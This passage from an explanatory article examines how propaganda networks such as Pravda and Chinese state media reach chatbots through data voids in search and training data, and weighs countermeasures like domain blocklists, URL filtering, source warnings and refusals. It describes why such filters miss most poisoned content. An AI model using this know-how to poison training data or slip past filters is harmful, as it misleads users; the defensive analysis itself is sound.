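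### Why gaps in coverage matter on both routes

When a chatbot searches, it can compare a doubtful article only with the other results. If none of them contradicts the article, the chatbot may repeat it, as OpenAI's o3 did with fan fiction. The same can happen with a question about an obscure village. If several sites carry copies of one report, those copies may outweigh a better source.

In training, a gap in reliable coverage leaves less text to contradict a false claim. Fifty propaganda articles would make up 5% of the text on a subject with 1,000 reliable articles, but 83% on a subject with ten. The model is also less likely to know enough to find the claim implausible, and it has less to check the source's record against. Censors can create such gaps on purpose. In the collection Waight and colleagues studied, the share of documents matching state media rose as high as 24% among those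 mentioning particular political leaders and institutions.

Alyukov and colleagues treat data voids and manipulation as competing explanations, and note that the network copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately instead of targeting neglected subjects. But a network that copies nearly everything will fill many data voids without aiming at them. An article in Riddle, an online journal about Russia, also argues that the findings on data voids don't contradict NewsGuard's. Why chatbots sometimes use the network's articles is a separate question from whether its operators intend to influence models.

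### What developers can do

Developers can exclude known propaganda sites from searches. GDI tried this with Claude and a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample was small, but blocking may have had little effect because, as NewsGuard points out, the network keeps adding new domains, and blocking all of them would still leave the outlets it copies.

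Filtering training data by web address has a similar weakness. Meta told NPR that it filters its training data, and DFRLab recommends checking public archives for propaganda before training. But only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from known government or news sites. A filter or source label based on those addresses would miss the other 88%.

A chatbot can also tell users where a claim comes from. When NPR asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. Anthropic says it designed Claude to point out when sources conflict or have a particular viewpoint. Such warnings are less useful when they come late. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could not find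 official confirmation.

Chatbots could also decline to answer. They did this more often in 2024, when NewsGuard found that they repeated false claims about the news 18% of the time. A year later the rate was 35%. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi, quoted by Mezha, attributes the increase to chatbots using live search results where they used to refuse. But refusing would also withhold the correct answers that chatbots now often find.

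Publishing reliable information helps both when models read and when they learn. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are more often wrong where there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. He and others have found that fact-checks can greatly improve models' answers when they enter the training data. But someone has to write a fact-check for each false claim, while the Pravda network can copy thousands of articles a day.
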